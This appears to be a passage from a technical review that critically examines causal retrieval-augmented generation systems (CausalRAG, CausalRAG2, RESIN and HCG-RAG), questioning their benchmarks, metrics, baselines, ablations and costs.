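The arrow from attention to contract also doesn't show how uncertain the causal link is, so a reader who sees only the arrow can't judge it. Singh and colleagues measured attention by how buyers responded in more than 40 email negotiations at one firm, and found that it was a leading indicator of a contract. A buyer who already intends to sign may simply respond more, which would make that intention a confounder. The study adjusted for known salesperson and customer factors and included a controlled experiment with professional salespeople, so the causal reading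 may well be right.

### The main comparison

For the main test, Wang and colleagues used academic texts totalling 21,285 tokens from OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. A language model wrote five questions per document, with answers that appear word for word in the text. GPT-4o-mini was the language model in every system and the judge for the three Ragas measures.

CausalRAG ran with k = s = 3. The other systems also used k = 3, which meant three chunks for ordinary RAG and three links for HippoRAG2. The last column is the unweighted average of the other three.

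| System | Faithfulness | Context recall | Context precision | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 63.86 | 46.06 | 47.34 | 52.4 |
| GraphRAG, global search | 55.27 | 40.65 | 66.67 | 54.2 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 65.30 | 41.54 | 89.18 | 65.3 |
| HippoRAG2 | 67.36 | 47.22 | 73.72 | 62.8 |
| CausalRAG | 78.00 | 49.46 | 92.86 | 73.4 |

CausalRAG leads on every measure, most convincingly on faithfulness, where it is 10.6 points ahead of HippoRAG2. Its lead in recall is only 2.2 points, and the paper gives no margins of error. Its precision is almost double that of ordinary RAG, but GraphRAG's local search comes within 3.7 points without any causal step. (The paper's text gives GraphRAG's global search a recall of 47.22, but its chart assigns that score to HippoRAG2.)

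The documents were very short. In a preprint of the paper, Wang and colleagues describe them as the abstracts of 100 papers, which works out at about 213 tokens each. Each document had its own graph, and the systems searched one document at a time. A whole abstract of that length fits easily into the prompt without retrieval. The comparison has no baseline that does this, though its recall would presumably be close to 100. All five systems scored below 50, although every answer was supposed to appear word for word in the abstract. Something other than the difficulty of the search was holding the scores down, perhaps tiny chunks or a strict judge.

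The same k also gave the systems different amounts of material. If every node had three links, three steps from one starting node could reach as many as 3 + 6 + 12 = 21 others, and an abstract may not contain that many entities. CausalRAG was probably summarising most of each abstract, while HippoRAG2 had three links to work with. That could explain much of the difference between them.

The questions weren't especially causal either. The paper includes one full example, a 1989 abstract about the mathematical functions chemists use to calculate how electrons behave. Two of the five questions about it ask how or why something works, and the others ask for findings, a comparison and a percentage. The percentage question is also faulty, because it asks for the accuracy of the "most compact set" of functions for boron, but the abstract gives that figure for the most accurate set.

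### Longer documents and larger searches

Wang and colleagues also tested how document length affects the systems, using three versions of the marketing paper with 20 questions for each. The scores are averages of the same three measures.

| Version of the paper | Ordinary RAG | GraphRAG, global | GraphRAG, local | CausalRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract, about 250 tokens | 62.93 | 49.98 | 62.29 | 72.43 |
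| Introduction, about 1,000 tokens | 63.69 | 57.21 | 65.32 | 74.86 |
| Full text, about 16,000 tokens | 74.72 | 76.37 | 84.27 | 91.69 |

CausalRAG's lead over the best rival was smaller on the full text (7.4 points) than on the abstract or the introduction (9.5 points on each). Wang and colleagues argue that CausalRAG can trace causal relationships across long documents, where a cause and its effect may be pages apart, but if that were the source of its advantage, its lead should grow with length. Every system scored higher on the full text than on the abstract, although there was far more to search, so the full-text questions may have been easier.

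This is one document, and a favourable one, because experts had checked the graphs the model extracted from it. The comparison does not include HippoRAG2.

In a separate study, Wang and colleagues varied k and s, and CausalRAG's average score rose from 0.534 with both set to 1 to 0.824 with both set to 5. Most of the benefit from k came between 1 and 3, and the gains levelled off from 4 onwards. They recommend setting both to 3 to balance quality and efficiency.

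They present this as a guide to choosing settings, but it is also evidence about where the gains come from. Nothing in the paper suggests that the causal instructions changed between settings, so the 29-point rise came from giving the model more of the graph. This rise is more than three times CausalRAG's 8-point lead over GraphRAG's local search in the main test. Wang and colleagues did not test how much the other systems would improve with a higher k.

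### Whether causality made the difference

In Wang and colleagues' detailed description, CausalRAG expands its search along the links of the base graph, which are general relationships, and causality enters only when the model writes its report. Elsewhere they write that the search expands along causally linked paths. Bansal and Agarwal go further and describe CausalRAG as extracting directed causal links from the text, indexing them and searching along them, which would be a different design.

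For that report, CausalRAG prompts the model to describe the major causal pathways, without the option of saying there are none. It also prompts the model to assess the credibility of the causal claims, but the model has only the graph to judge them by. In the invented hospital, the graph might link the drug to severe cases and treated patients to a higher death rate. A model told to describe causal pathways could easily report that the drug causes death, and CausalRAG has no later step that would catch the mistake.

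One of the paper's examples blurs association and causation. To argue that similarity search misses causal connections, Wang and colleagues cite diapers and beer, which have little in common as topics but "may exhibit a causal connection". In the retail story behind the example, shoppers who buy one supposedly tend to buy the other. That is an association, and the usual explanation is a confounder, since parents of small children buy both.

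A simple ablation would show what the causal instructions contribute: collect the same nodes and links, but have the model write a plain summary of them instead of a causal one. The paper does not include this experiment, so CausalRAG's gains may come from having a model condense the material before it answers. Condensing alone can help a great deal, as the list of concepts did in the sandbox experiment.

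The measures may also favour CausalRAG because it writes its own context, whereas ordinary RAG uses the original text. Ragas checks faithfulness against the retrieved context, and in the sales example Wang and colleagues label the causal summary as CausalRAG's retrieved context. If they scored the main test the same way, an answer that repeated an invented link from the summary would count as faithful. Elsewhere they describe faithfulness as agreement with the reference documents, so they may have checked the answers against those instead.

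Context precision has a similar problem. If the summary counted as a single retrieved item, its precision on each question would be either 0 or 1, and it could score 1 with one useful line among many useless ones. Ordinary RAG, with three chunks, would score only a third if its one useful chunk came last.

It's also unclear what the precision scores measure, because Wang and colleagues report using Ragas but don't say whether they gave the judge their own causal definition of precision or the standard one. The causal definition would favour CausalRAG, whose instructions require it to write about causes, while under the standard one the score of 92.86 doesn't measure causality.

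None of the three measures tests whether an answer gets causes right. If CausalRAG's summary and answer both reversed a cause and its effect, for example by stating that winning a contract makes buyers pay attention, the answer could still be faithful to the summary. The study also did not score whether the final answers were correct. Bansal and Agarwal's survey still cites it as evidence that CausalRAG has better causal coherence than graph retrieval based on association. Their caveat about the small scale of the evidence doesn't cover this problem, because a larger test with the same measures would not detect such a reversal either. Their advice to use CausalRAG for root-cause analysis and high-stakes explanations therefore goes well beyond what Wang and colleagues tested.

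### The limitations that Wang and colleagues acknowledge

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that CausalRAG relies on the language model's existing knowledge both to build the graph and to identify causes, which they warn may limit it in specialised fields with new knowledge, such as medicine and law. This is a serious weakness in a RAG system, since people use RAG largely to supply knowledge the model lacks.

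The CausalRAG paper also acknowledges that identifying causal paths takes an additional model call for each question, but gives no figures for time or tokens. The preprint adds that expanding and analysing the paths takes more computation as documents get longer.

The largest gap the CausalRAG paper names is scale. Its longest text had about 16,000 tokens, and it proposes testing the method on many graphs built from documents of millions of tokens. Wang, Liang and colleagues' paper on CausalRAG2, which also reruns the original system on larger collections, describes earlier attempts to add causality to RAG as typically limited to local or single-document contexts.

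## CausalRAG2: causal links between distant parts of a corpus

The original CausalRAG, which Wang and colleagues tested on abstracts and one longer paper, built a separate small graph for each document. In a single graph of hundreds of papers, however, nodes on the same topic have many links to each other and few to anything else, so a search that starts in one cluster tends to stay there. In *HugRAG*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) proposed extra links that let the search move between clusters when a language model judges that one is causally relevant to the other. They renamed the system CausalRAG2 when they published it at the machine learning conference ICML.

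The graphs that models extract from text are often very sparse, which makes the problem worse. The graph for HotpotQA has 20,354 nodes and 15,789 links. Each link reduces the number of separate pieces by at most one, so this graph has at least 4,565 pieces with no path between them. A search that only follows these links cannot leave the piece it starts in.

### Modules and gates

CausalRAG2 prepares its graph in advance, much as GraphRAG does. It extracts entities and relationships with a version of GraphRAG's prompt and merges duplicates such as "J. Biden" and "Joe Biden". The Leiden algorithm then divides the graph into several levels of modules, which correspond to GraphRAG's communities, and a language model summarizes each module.

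The new element is the causal gate, a link between two modules. The system adds a gate if the model reads the two modules' summaries and finds a plausible "causal or logical" dependency between them. To reduce the number of model calls, the system starts with the largest modules and works down. Once it has linked two modules, it doesn't check either of them against the smaller modules inside the other, because it assumes the link already covers them.

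Wang and colleagues write gates as arrows in their formulas, but gates are undirected. The search can cross a gate in either direction, and the gate doesn't record which module holds the cause.

### How the search crosses a gate

The search starts from the three entities and three modules that best match the question. The score s combines embedding similarity, with a weight of 0.7, and shared words, with a weight of 0.3. A further rule avoids starting points that are too similar to each other. The search then repeatedly moves to the neighbouring node v with the highest gain:

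Gain(v) = s(q, v) × γ^t × w

Here q is the question, t is the number of steps from the start, and γ is a penalty for distance, 0.7 by default. The weight w depends on the link that leads to v. It is 1.2 for a gate, 1.0 for a link between a module and its contents, and 0.8 for an ordinary relationship. The search stops when the gain falls below a threshold or the retrieved text reaches a size limit.

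In the invented hospital example, suppose the search for "Does the drug lower deaths?" starts at a module about the drug and can move to either of two nodes. The first, on deaths from side effects, closely matches the question and has a score of 0.60. The second, on how doctors assess patients on arrival, has an embedding similarity of 0.60 but a word overlap of only 0.10, so its score is 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.45.

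| Next node | Link | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from side effects | Ordinary | 0.60 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336 |
| How doctors assess patients | Gate | 0.45 × 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.378 |

The search goes to the doctors' assessments first, although they match the question less well. With an ordinary link, their gain would have been 0.252, and they would have come second. In this way, a gate could retrieve the passage on who gets the drug, which ordinary RAG may miss, but only if the model had identified the two modules as related before anyone asked the question.

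### The filter that is supposed to remove spurious evidence

A wide search also collects irrelevant material, so CausalRAG2 filters what it finds. It gives each retrieved item a short label, then sends the list and the question to a language model. The model returns the items to keep, the items to treat as spurious, and a draft answer. A final model call generates the answer from the text of the kept items, with the draft as an optional aid.

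Statisticians call a correlation spurious if it doesn't reflect a causal effect, like the one between the drug and the higher death rate. The filter's prompt casts the model as a "causality analyst" but uses "spurious" to mean unimportant: "output the least important items as the spurious information". The overall death rates are important to the question, so a model that follows the prompt will probably keep them. The prompt also doesn't describe how to recognise a confounder.

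One of the paper's examples suggests that the filter's causal judgement can be wrong. The question is how the activity of an enzyme in oil palms changes when the plants lack phosphorus. The filter's draft answer was that activity should rise, which a model might expect from general knowledge of plants. According to the source text, activity was higher when phosphorus was plentiful. The final call used the text and got the direction right. The search had found the sentence with the answer among its starting points, before it crossed any gate.

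Wang and colleagues ran the filter three times with each of three models to see whether it kept the same items. They measured this with Jaccard similarity, the number of items kept in both of two runs divided by the number kept in at least one. It averaged 0.96 for Qwen3-4B, 0.85 for GPT-oss-120B and 0.53 for Llama-3.2-3B. They conclude that reliable causal judgement needs a large enough model, but the most consistent model has 4 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-oss-120B's 120 billion. The test also doesn't measure accuracy, since a filter can make the same mistake in all three runs.

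### HolisQA and the main results

Many question sets have answers that are a name or a date, and Wang and colleagues argue that a system can do well on them by finding a single correct node. They built HolisQA to require more. It covers biology, business, computer science, medicine and psychology, with about 1.7 million characters of scientific papers from 2025 for each subject. They gave a language model one continuous stretch of a paper at a time and had it write questions whose answers take two to four sentences and combine at least three sentences of the source. Two experts checked 200 of the computer science questions, with their answers and evidence, and judged 96.8% fully valid on average.

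HolisQA tests whether a system can read several sentences together, and only some of its questions are about causes. All the evidence for a question comes from one stretch of text, so a system has to find that stretch but rarely has to join facts from distant parts of the collection, which is what the gates are for.

GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, built the graphs and wrote the answers for every system. The table gives token F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference answer. The "standard sets" are MS MARCO, Natural Questions, 2WikiMultiHopQA, QASC and HotpotQA. The averages give each subject or set equal weight.

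| System | F1, computer science | F1, all HolisQA subjects | Context recall, all HolisQA subjects | F1, five standard sets | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 18.93 | 17.0 | 0 | 7.7 | 554 |
| Ordinary RAG | 28.87 | 33.8 | 50.4 | 8.3 | 1,017 |
| HippoRAG2 | 16.94 | 18.4 | 29.6 | 25.0 | 3,126 |
| LeanRAG | 30.51 | 37.9 | 58.6 | 31.1 | 5,031 |
| CausalRAG | 30.98 | 36.7 | 52.9 | 24.1 | 5,468 |
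| CausalRAG2 | 31.60 | 39.8 | 64.2 | 39.6 | 5,076 |

CausalRAG2 has the highest F1 on all five HolisQA subjects and on every standard set except QASC. It beats the original CausalRAG by an average of 3 points on HolisQA and 15.5 on the standard sets.

The 0.62-point lead in computer science is about the size of the noise. In a separate study, Wang and colleagues varied four settings one at a time, so each series includes a run with the default values. Those four runs should be identical, but their F1 scores range from 31.12 to 31.63.

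The strongest competing method is *LeanRAG* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues). It also links clusters of a graph to each other, but it groups items by similar meaning and uses no causal labels. It scores 1.8 points lower than CausalRAG2 on HolisQA and 8.5 points lower on the standard sets.

This test also reruns the original CausalRAG on larger collections, and the results are much weaker than in its own paper. LeanRAG beats it on F1 in four of the five HolisQA subjects and on all five standard sets. Ordinary RAG beats it in business, by 47.57 to 45.20. CausalRAG has higher answer relevancy than LeanRAG in every HolisQA subject, so its answers may keep closer to the question. But the rerun gives little reason to think summarising causal paths helps more than a good non-causal graph.

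### Baselines that do worse than no retrieval

Some baselines in this comparison look broken. On HotpotQA, ordinary RAG scored 6.68, less than half of the 14.38 that GPT-5-nano scored without any documents. Irrelevant passages can lower a score, but ordinary RAG retrieved 43.17% of the needed evidence on this set. It answered 53.9% of HotpotQA questions correctly in Chen and colleagues' tests of LogicRAG, though with a different model and an LLM judge. HippoRAG2 also scored below the no-retrieval baseline in computer science and psychology, although it was the best graph system in the GraphRAG-Bench results.

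On HotpotQA, CausalRAG2 retrieved 40.30% of the evidence, less than ordinary RAG and five other systems did. Its F1 was 64.83, almost ten times that of ordinary RAG, and better retrieval can't explain that gap.

Answer length might explain the large gains on the standard sets. If the reference answer is a two-word name, a 20-word sentence that contains the name has a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is only 0.18. CausalRAG2's prompt asks for a concise answer and gives the model a short draft. If the ordinary RAG baseline wrote full sentences, it would lose most of its score even when its answers were right. These gains are therefore weak evidence that causal gates help. HolisQA is a fairer comparison because its reference answers are several sentences long.

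Ordinary RAG also received less text than CausalRAG2. All systems started from three items, but ordinary RAG used about 1,000 tokens per question, including the answer, while CausalRAG2 used about 5,000. A baseline with 15 chunks would have shown how much of the remaining gain comes from the extra text.

### Causal, similar and random gates

In the most informative experiment, Wang and colleagues changed only the gates. Using 500 computer science questions from HolisQA, they replaced the causal gates with the same number of gates between random modules, or between the modules with the most similar summaries. In other runs, they added random gates to the causal ones, increasing the total by 25%, or removed 25% of the causal gates.

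| Gates | F1 | Context recall | Answer relevancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 31.62 | 60.98 | 58.31 |
| Causal, plus 25% random gates | 27.87 | 60.36 | 52.65 |
| Causal, with 25% removed | 28.60 | 57.26 | 54.23 |
| Similar modules | 24.87 | 59.37 | 47.14 |
| Random | 23.86 | 59.26 | 46.65 |

Causal gates beat random ones by almost 8 points of F1, far more than the half-point noise. This is better evidence than the original CausalRAG has, because it shows that not just any set of shortcuts between modules would do as well.

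It is less clear that the gates are better because they are causal. A language model read both modules' summaries before creating a causal gate, but no model checked the random gates or the gates between similar modules. The advantage may come from this screening rather than from causality. Testing that would require having the model choose an equal number of gates by answering a question without the word "causal", such as whether someone reading about one module would need the other.

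The table also doesn't show how much causal gates improve on having no gates. With random gates, CausalRAG2 scored 5 points below ordinary RAG's result for computer science, and its answer relevancy was below that of GPT-5-nano with no documents. Bad gates therefore hurt performance, which probably accounts for part of the gap between causal and random gates.

Replacing all the causal gates with random ones lowered context recall by less than 2 points and F1 by almost 8. Removing a quarter of the causal gates lowered recall more than replacing them all did, so recall seems to depend more on how many gates there are than on which modules they connect.

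The scores may diverge because recall covers more text than the answering model reads. *RESIN* (Meng, Parekh and Han, 2026) traced a question about how a mangrove population tolerates cold. The evidence CausalRAG2 exported for measuring recall included findings on genetic variation and on how the plants process their genes, but these were missing from both the final prompt and the answer. If recall covers everything the search collects, it can stay high while irrelevant passages displace useful ones from the final prompt.

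Wang and colleagues also tested the system with parts switched off. Adding gates without the causal filter raised recall but lowered F1, because the search brought in more irrelevant text. Using the gates and filter together worked best. This fits the sandbox results, where distractors lowered the scores of most models, and it means the gates are useful only with a good filter. The filter would help any system that retrieves too much, whether or not that system is causal.

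### Distance and priority

Two of the settings Wang and colleagues varied relate to the main idea, that a search should favour causal links to distant modules. The first is the weight of a gate.

| Weight of a gate | F1 | Context recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 30.22 | 58.18 |
| 0.8 | 31.60 | 60.94 |
| 1.0 | 30.75 | 61.58 |
| 1.2 (default) | 31.12 | 60.17 |
| 1.4 | 30.57 | 59.70 |
| 1.6 | 29.02 | 57.57 |

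F1 is highest at a gate weight of 0.8, the same weight as an ordinary link. The differences between 0.8 and 1.4 are small enough to be noise, so giving gates priority doesn't seem to help, and a weight of 1.6 makes results worse. All three scores at 0.8 are identical to CausalRAG2's computer science scores in the main comparison, so the published result may come from a run in which gates had no priority over ordinary links, although the paper lists 1.2 as the default.

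The second setting is γ, the penalty for distance. A low value keeps the search close to its starting points.

| γ | F1 | Context recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 32.53 | 55.94 |
| 0.5 | 33.09 | 57.19 |
| 0.6 | 32.66 | 58.29 |
| 0.7 (default) | 31.54 | 60.49 |
| 0.8 | 30.62 | 60.69 |
| 0.9 | 28.60 | 61.03 |

As the search reaches further, it finds more of the evidence, but the answers get worse. F1 is highest at 0.5, where each step halves a node's score, so a node three steps away keeps an eighth of it. This isn't surprising, since the evidence for a HolisQA question sits in one stretch of text. A longer reach might work better on a test with evidence scattered over many papers.

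Wang and colleagues found that the search reached more of the nodes that hold gold evidence, and in fewer steps, with gates on than with gates off. The improvement on HolisQA was statistically significant. For a question about what affects the value of manufacturing firms in the energy sector, for example, the search started among modules on energy policy and corporate governance, and gates led it to an Indonesian study in an isolated module. The other systems retrieved nothing relevant.

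### Whether the gates are causal

Two experts with PhD-level knowledge checked 200 randomly chosen gates. Wang and colleagues report that 191 were valid causal relationships and that the experts agreed on 92% of the gates. The experts therefore disagreed on 16 gates and can both have accepted at most 184, so at least 7 of the 191 were rejected by one expert. The acceptance rate is still high, but the audit had no comparison group, so we don't know how many random pairs of modules the experts would have accepted as plausibly connected. It also covered only the gates that the model created, so it can't show how many causal connections the model missed.

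The gates the experts approved are also loose by the standards of causal research. Pearl's arrows join variables, but these gates join modules, which are collections of entities with a summary. One module in the oil palm example is called "Hebei-Liaoning-Yunnan Research Corridor", and it has no value that anyone could change to see what follows. In the question about manufacturing firms, the gates ran from modules on regulation and economics to modules on corporate finance in Southeast Asia. Almost any regulation affects the finances of almost any firm, so that link doesn't explain why this study answers the question.

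Wang and colleagues say they use "causal" for any logical dependency or sequence of events that a text describes. Under that definition, a gate is a model's judgement that two topics are connected by more than similar wording. Their summary for general readers makes the stronger claim that the method identifies "meaningful causal connections" and filters out misleading associations. Their scores don't measure this filtering, because neither HolisQA nor the standard sets contain questions designed to make a model mistake a correlation for a cause. Token F1 would also barely change if an answer swapped the two.

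In the invented hospital, a gate could connect the module on the drug with the module on how doctors assess patients. This would improve retrieval, but the gate would not record that severity affects both treatment and death. The model would still have to work out from the passages that severity is a confounder.

### A system that searches HolisQA without a causal graph

Meng and colleagues used HolisQA to test RESIN, a system from October 2026 that stores some causal links but does not follow them. A language model breaks each paper into short records of six kinds, including facts about a named entity, causal links and conditional rules. A model then splits each question into at most four smaller ones. The system finds the ten most similar records for each, looks up the passages they came from, and gives the model a selection of them. The search uses plain embedding similarity, as in ordinary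 RAG.

RESIN's F1 is higher than CausalRAG2's published score in four of the five subjects, by 19 points in computer science, 12 in biology, 9 in medicine and 2 in psychology. CausalRAG2 is 2 points ahead in business. RESIN's context recall is between 78% and 86%, compared with 61% to 70% for CausalRAG2.

The comparison is not fair. RESIN used about 30,000 tokens per question, six times as many as CausalRAG2. RESIN's prompt also asked for 55 to 85 words and the exact technical terms of the source, which should raise a score based on shared words. The model that judged recall was newer than the one Wang and colleagues used. Still, a system can evidently do very well on HolisQA without a causal search.

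An ablation also suggests that causal links help on HolisQA but that most of the needed evidence is more ordinary. On a subset of the questions, RESIN's recall was 89.3% with all six kinds of record, 77.9% with only the facts about entities and 65.9% with only the causal links, which ranked second among the six kinds. In another case that Meng and colleagues describe, a user asked how a certain gene contributes to plant growth and what suggests that a hormone regulates it. CausalRAG2's final prompt had the evidence on regulation but nothing on growth, so the answer left out the gene's role in growth. Meng and colleagues selected these cases because RESIN did better, so the cases don't show how often CausalRAG2 fails this way.

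### Costs

Building the CausalRAG2 graph used about 9,900 model tokens per 1,000 tokens of text, at a reported cost of $0.0015. At that rate, the biology papers, roughly 430,000 tokens in all, would cost about 64 cents. GraphRAG used about 20,200 tokens per 1,000 and HippoRAG2 about 5,400. Each question to CausalRAG2 cost $0.00049, roughly four times as much as with ordinary RAG, and took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.64.

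The reported token use for the gates is implausibly low. CausalRAG2 used exactly 100 more tokens per 1,000 than the original CausalRAG, which doesn't summarise modules or check gates. For the biology papers, that leaves about 43,000 tokens for both tasks. The published procedure compares every pair of modules on the same level, which in biology means about 6,250 pairs. That allows about seven tokens per pair, too few to include two module summaries. The system may check only a preselected list of pairs, as another passage of the paper implies, or the reported figure may be an estimate.

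The question matters in practice because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of modules. One level of the HotpotQA graph has 1,344 modules and therefore about 900,000 pairs. Meng and colleagues tried to build the full CausalRAG2 index for their comparison and report that it did not finish "within a practical window". A smaller run on biology questions finished, and its scores closely matched the published ones.

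## HCG-RAG: a small causal graph of a medical corpus

HCG-RAG (Hierarchical Causal Graph RAG) first uses a language model to decide which kinds of variable matter in a subject, then looks only for causal arrows between them. CausalRAG and CausalRAG2 instead extract everything they can from the documents and look for causes afterwards. Saouda and colleagues, who built HCG-RAG at the Boston Consulting Group, wanted a graph small enough for a doctor to read and correct. For a corpus of cancer guidelines, their graphs have 333 to 1,583 nodes, while the graphs from GraphRAG, LightRAG and FastGraphRAG each have about 5,000 or more.

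### Choosing the variables first

The user first names the outcomes of interest, such as "Patient Outcome". A language model then reads the corpus chunk by chunk and writes a vocabulary of variable types, each with slots to fill. For example, a type for a treatment's efficacy against a disease becomes a concrete variable when its slots are filled with "chemotherapy" and "non-small-cell lung cancer". The full medical vocabulary has 173 types, and the one for epilepsy has 91.

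After this stage, the list of types is fixed. The system can still add variables for new diseases or treatments, but only if they fit an existing type. This keeps the graph small, because most things a guideline mentions never get a node.

Some of the types are not variables in Pearl's sense. One covers "methods used to detect and confirm disease", and another covers the stage that doctors assign to a cancer. According to the stage type's description, diagnostic findings determine the stage, which guides the choice of therapy. A scan determines the stage a doctor records, but it doesn't change how far the cancer has spread. An arrow from scan to stage therefore follows the order of doctors' reasoning, which is useful for finding passages but is a loose use of "causal".

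### Proposing the arrows

Asking a model about every pair of variables would take many model calls, so HCG-RAG proposes arrows in two rounds. In the first, the model checks ordered pairs of types for whether the first could affect the second. If so, as with treatment efficacy and survival, the pair becomes a template. In the second round, the model applies each template to concrete variables, checking, for instance, whether the efficacy of chemotherapy for one lung cancer affects survival with that cancer. Each arrow comes with a short description of the mechanism and a confidence score.

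With M types, the work has an upper limit:

judgements ≤ M × (M − 1) + Σ (source variables × target variables), summed over the templates

Suppose there are 10 types with 5 variables each. Checking every pair of the 50 variables would take 50 × 50 = 2,500 judgements. The first round takes 10 × 9 = 90. If 8 templates survive, the second round takes 8 × 5 × 5 = 200, for a total of 290. The saving depends on how many pairs of types the first round rejects. If all 90 became templates, the total would be 2,340, almost as many as checking every pair of variables.

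Saouda and colleagues present the formula as a limit on calls to the model, but it counts judgements about pairs, and their own builds used far fewer than one call per pair. The 902-node graph has 8,846 arrows and took 833 calls, so each call must have settled at least ten pairs on average.

The system then attaches passages to each arrow. If the model quoted the source when it proposed the arrow, the system finds the chunk that contains the quotation. It also uses embedding similarity to compare the arrow's text, including the mechanism, with every chunk, and attaches up to two close matches.

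### A search that returns only passages

HCG-RAG searches its graph without calling a language model. It compares the embedding of the question with those of the variables, picks the five best-matching types, and takes up to three variables from each. From these starting variables, at most 15, it follows arrows forwards for up to four steps. Each outcome it reaches has a "cone", the set of collected variables that lead to it. The system ranks the outcomes by how many starting variables are in their cones, keeps the top six, and gathers the passages attached to the arrows along the way.

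The answering model receives the question and these passages. It never sees a node, an arrow or a description of a mechanism.

A search that follows arrows only forwards can miss confounders. In the invented hospital, a search that starts at the drug reaches death but can't go back up the arrow to severity. It includes severity only if that variable resembles the question closely enough to be a starting point. The similarity threshold is low, so severity may well qualify, and the passage attached to the arrow from drug to death may mention it anyway. But the search has no step that looks for common causes, even though a causal graph makes them easy to find.

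The limit of four steps is also loose. The 902-node graph has almost ten arrows for every variable, so four steps from 15 starting points could reach much of it. Most of the narrowing must come from the choice of six outcomes.

### Results on the cancer guidelines

The main test used the 2,062 questions about cancer guidelines in the medical part of GraphRAG-Bench, a benchmark by Xiang and colleagues. Every system used OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini to write its answers, GLM-4.7 judged them, and the scores are averages of five runs. Correctness is scored from 0 to 1.

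| System | Nodes | Links | Correctness | Model calls to build | Build time (minutes) | Prompt tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | – | – | 0.608 | 0 | under 1 | 7,500 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 5,130 | 10,625 | 0.654 | 17,638 | 28 | 18,664 |
| LightRAG | 4,867 | 8,104 | 0.673 | 4,423 | 34 | 26,545 |
| FastGraphRAG | 5,807 | 19,032 | 0.690 | 2,882 | 13 | 9,054 |
| HCG-RAG, extra small | 333 | 978 | 0.664 | 131 | 8 | 12,700 |
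| HCG-RAG, small | 902 | 8,846 | 0.668 | 833 | 26 | 11,430 |
| HCG-RAG, medium | 1,064 | 8,455 | 0.679 | 1,167 | 27 | 12,080 |
| HCG-RAG, large | 1,583 | 17,104 | 0.669 | 2,214 | 42 | 10,730 |

HCG-RAG's medium graph beats ordinary RAG by 0.070 and trails FastGraphRAG by 0.011, with less than a fifth of its nodes. The deficit is statistically significant with GLM-4.7 as judge but disappears with a second judge, Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5. HCG-RAG also covers more of the reference facts in summaries and creative answers, scoring 0.616 to FastGraphRAG's 0.525.

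FastGraphRAG, which has no causal arrows, outscores the medium graph on all four types of question. On complex reasoning, where causal chains ought to help most, it scores 0.677 and the medium graph scores 0.662.

The graph has few nodes but many links, and the medium version has slightly more links than LightRAG's graph. An expert could read through 173 types in one sitting, as Saouda and colleagues point out, but checking 8,455 links is a much bigger job. Building the graph takes few model calls, but the medium version still took twice as long to build as FastGraphRAG's graph.

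The results hardly depend on how many arrows the graph has. The large graph has 17 times as many arrows as the extra small one but scores only 0.005 higher. Saouda and colleagues conclude that a few hundred variables capture what matters in the subject. Another possible explanation is that the arrows contribute little, and most of the benefit comes from matching the question to well-chosen variables and their passages.

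Three features of the test favour HCG-RAG. Saouda and colleagues tuned its search thresholds on this benchmark, and the medium graph is the best of four versions. The comparison also leaves out HippoRAG2, the strongest graph system overall in the original GraphRAG-Bench tests. Finally, the questions may suit this kind of graph. Xiang and colleagues had a model write them, with some human checking, from a graph whose links, such as symptom to diagnosis, resemble many of HCG-RAG's, although Saouda and colleagues call the questions expert-authored.

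Differences in prompts could also explain some of the gaps, because the competing systems kept their default settings apart from the models. In *RAGU* (Komarov, Bondarenko and colleagues, 2026), a prompt that asked for a single direct answer raised ordinary RAG from 0.553 to 0.717 on a set of biomedical questions with short reference answers, with the same retrieval. That gain is more than twice HCG-RAG's lead over ordinary RAG. Baseline scores also vary widely between studies. On the medical fact questions, LightRAG scored 0.733 in Saouda and colleagues' test, 0.633 in Xiang and colleagues' and about 0.26 in the test by Komarov and colleagues, who used other models to build the graph and judge the answers.

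### EpilepsyQA and the tie with GraphRAG

For a test closer to their purpose, Saouda and colleagues created EpilepsyQA from two open-access epilepsy textbooks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 700 questions with answers. Two board-certified neurologists reviewed all of them, corrected answers and removed bad questions, which left 375. Of these, 102 ask about mechanisms, 102 ask about multi-step causal chains, 69 ask for a synthesis, 57 involve clinical reasoning, 39 are counterfactual and only 6 ask for a plain fact.

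| System | Nodes | Links | Correctness, GLM-4.7 as judge | Correctness, Kimi-K2.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | – | – | 0.397 | 0.388 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 4,335 | 5,642 | 0.606 | 0.634 |
| GraphRAG, global search | 4,335 | 5,642 | 0.562 | 0.609 |
| LightRAG | 4,148 | 4,919 | 0.334 | 0.322 |
| FastGraphRAG | 5,227 | 9,676 | 0.569 | 0.566 |
| HCG-RAG, extra small | 218 | 1,311 | 0.607 | 0.600 |
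| HCG-RAG, small | 427 | 6,617 | 0.604 | 0.605 |
| HCG-RAG, medium | 468 | 5,223 | 0.604 | 0.605 |
| HCG-RAG, large | 624 | 8,708 | 0.611 | 0.611 |

HCG-RAG's lead over ordinary RAG is about 0.21 here, three times its lead on the cancer guidelines. Saouda and colleagues attribute the larger lead to the share of questions that need several steps of reasoning, which they put at 80%. But the extra small graph also leads by 0.207 on the six plain fact questions, which should not need a chain of reasoning. Six questions are too few to prove much, but ordinary RAG may have worked badly on this corpus. In one of the medical examples, an answer with the wrong diagnosis still scored 0.380, so an average of 0.397 is very low.

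The tie with GraphRAG's local search matters more because GraphRAG's links carry no causal meaning. If it does as well as HCG-RAG on questions written to test mechanisms and causal chains, then a system doesn't need causal links to get the gain over ordinary RAG. Saouda and colleagues accept a version of this, arguing that the benefit comes from organising the graph at a higher level, through either community summaries or a fixed causal vocabulary.

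The evidence for that broader claim is thin. When GLM-4.7 is the judge, GraphRAG's global search, which uses the same communities, scores slightly below FastGraphRAG, which has none. On the cancer guidelines, FastGraphRAG beats both organised systems. Only two organised systems were compared, and they differ from the others in many other ways, so it is hard to attribute differences in score to organisation in particular.

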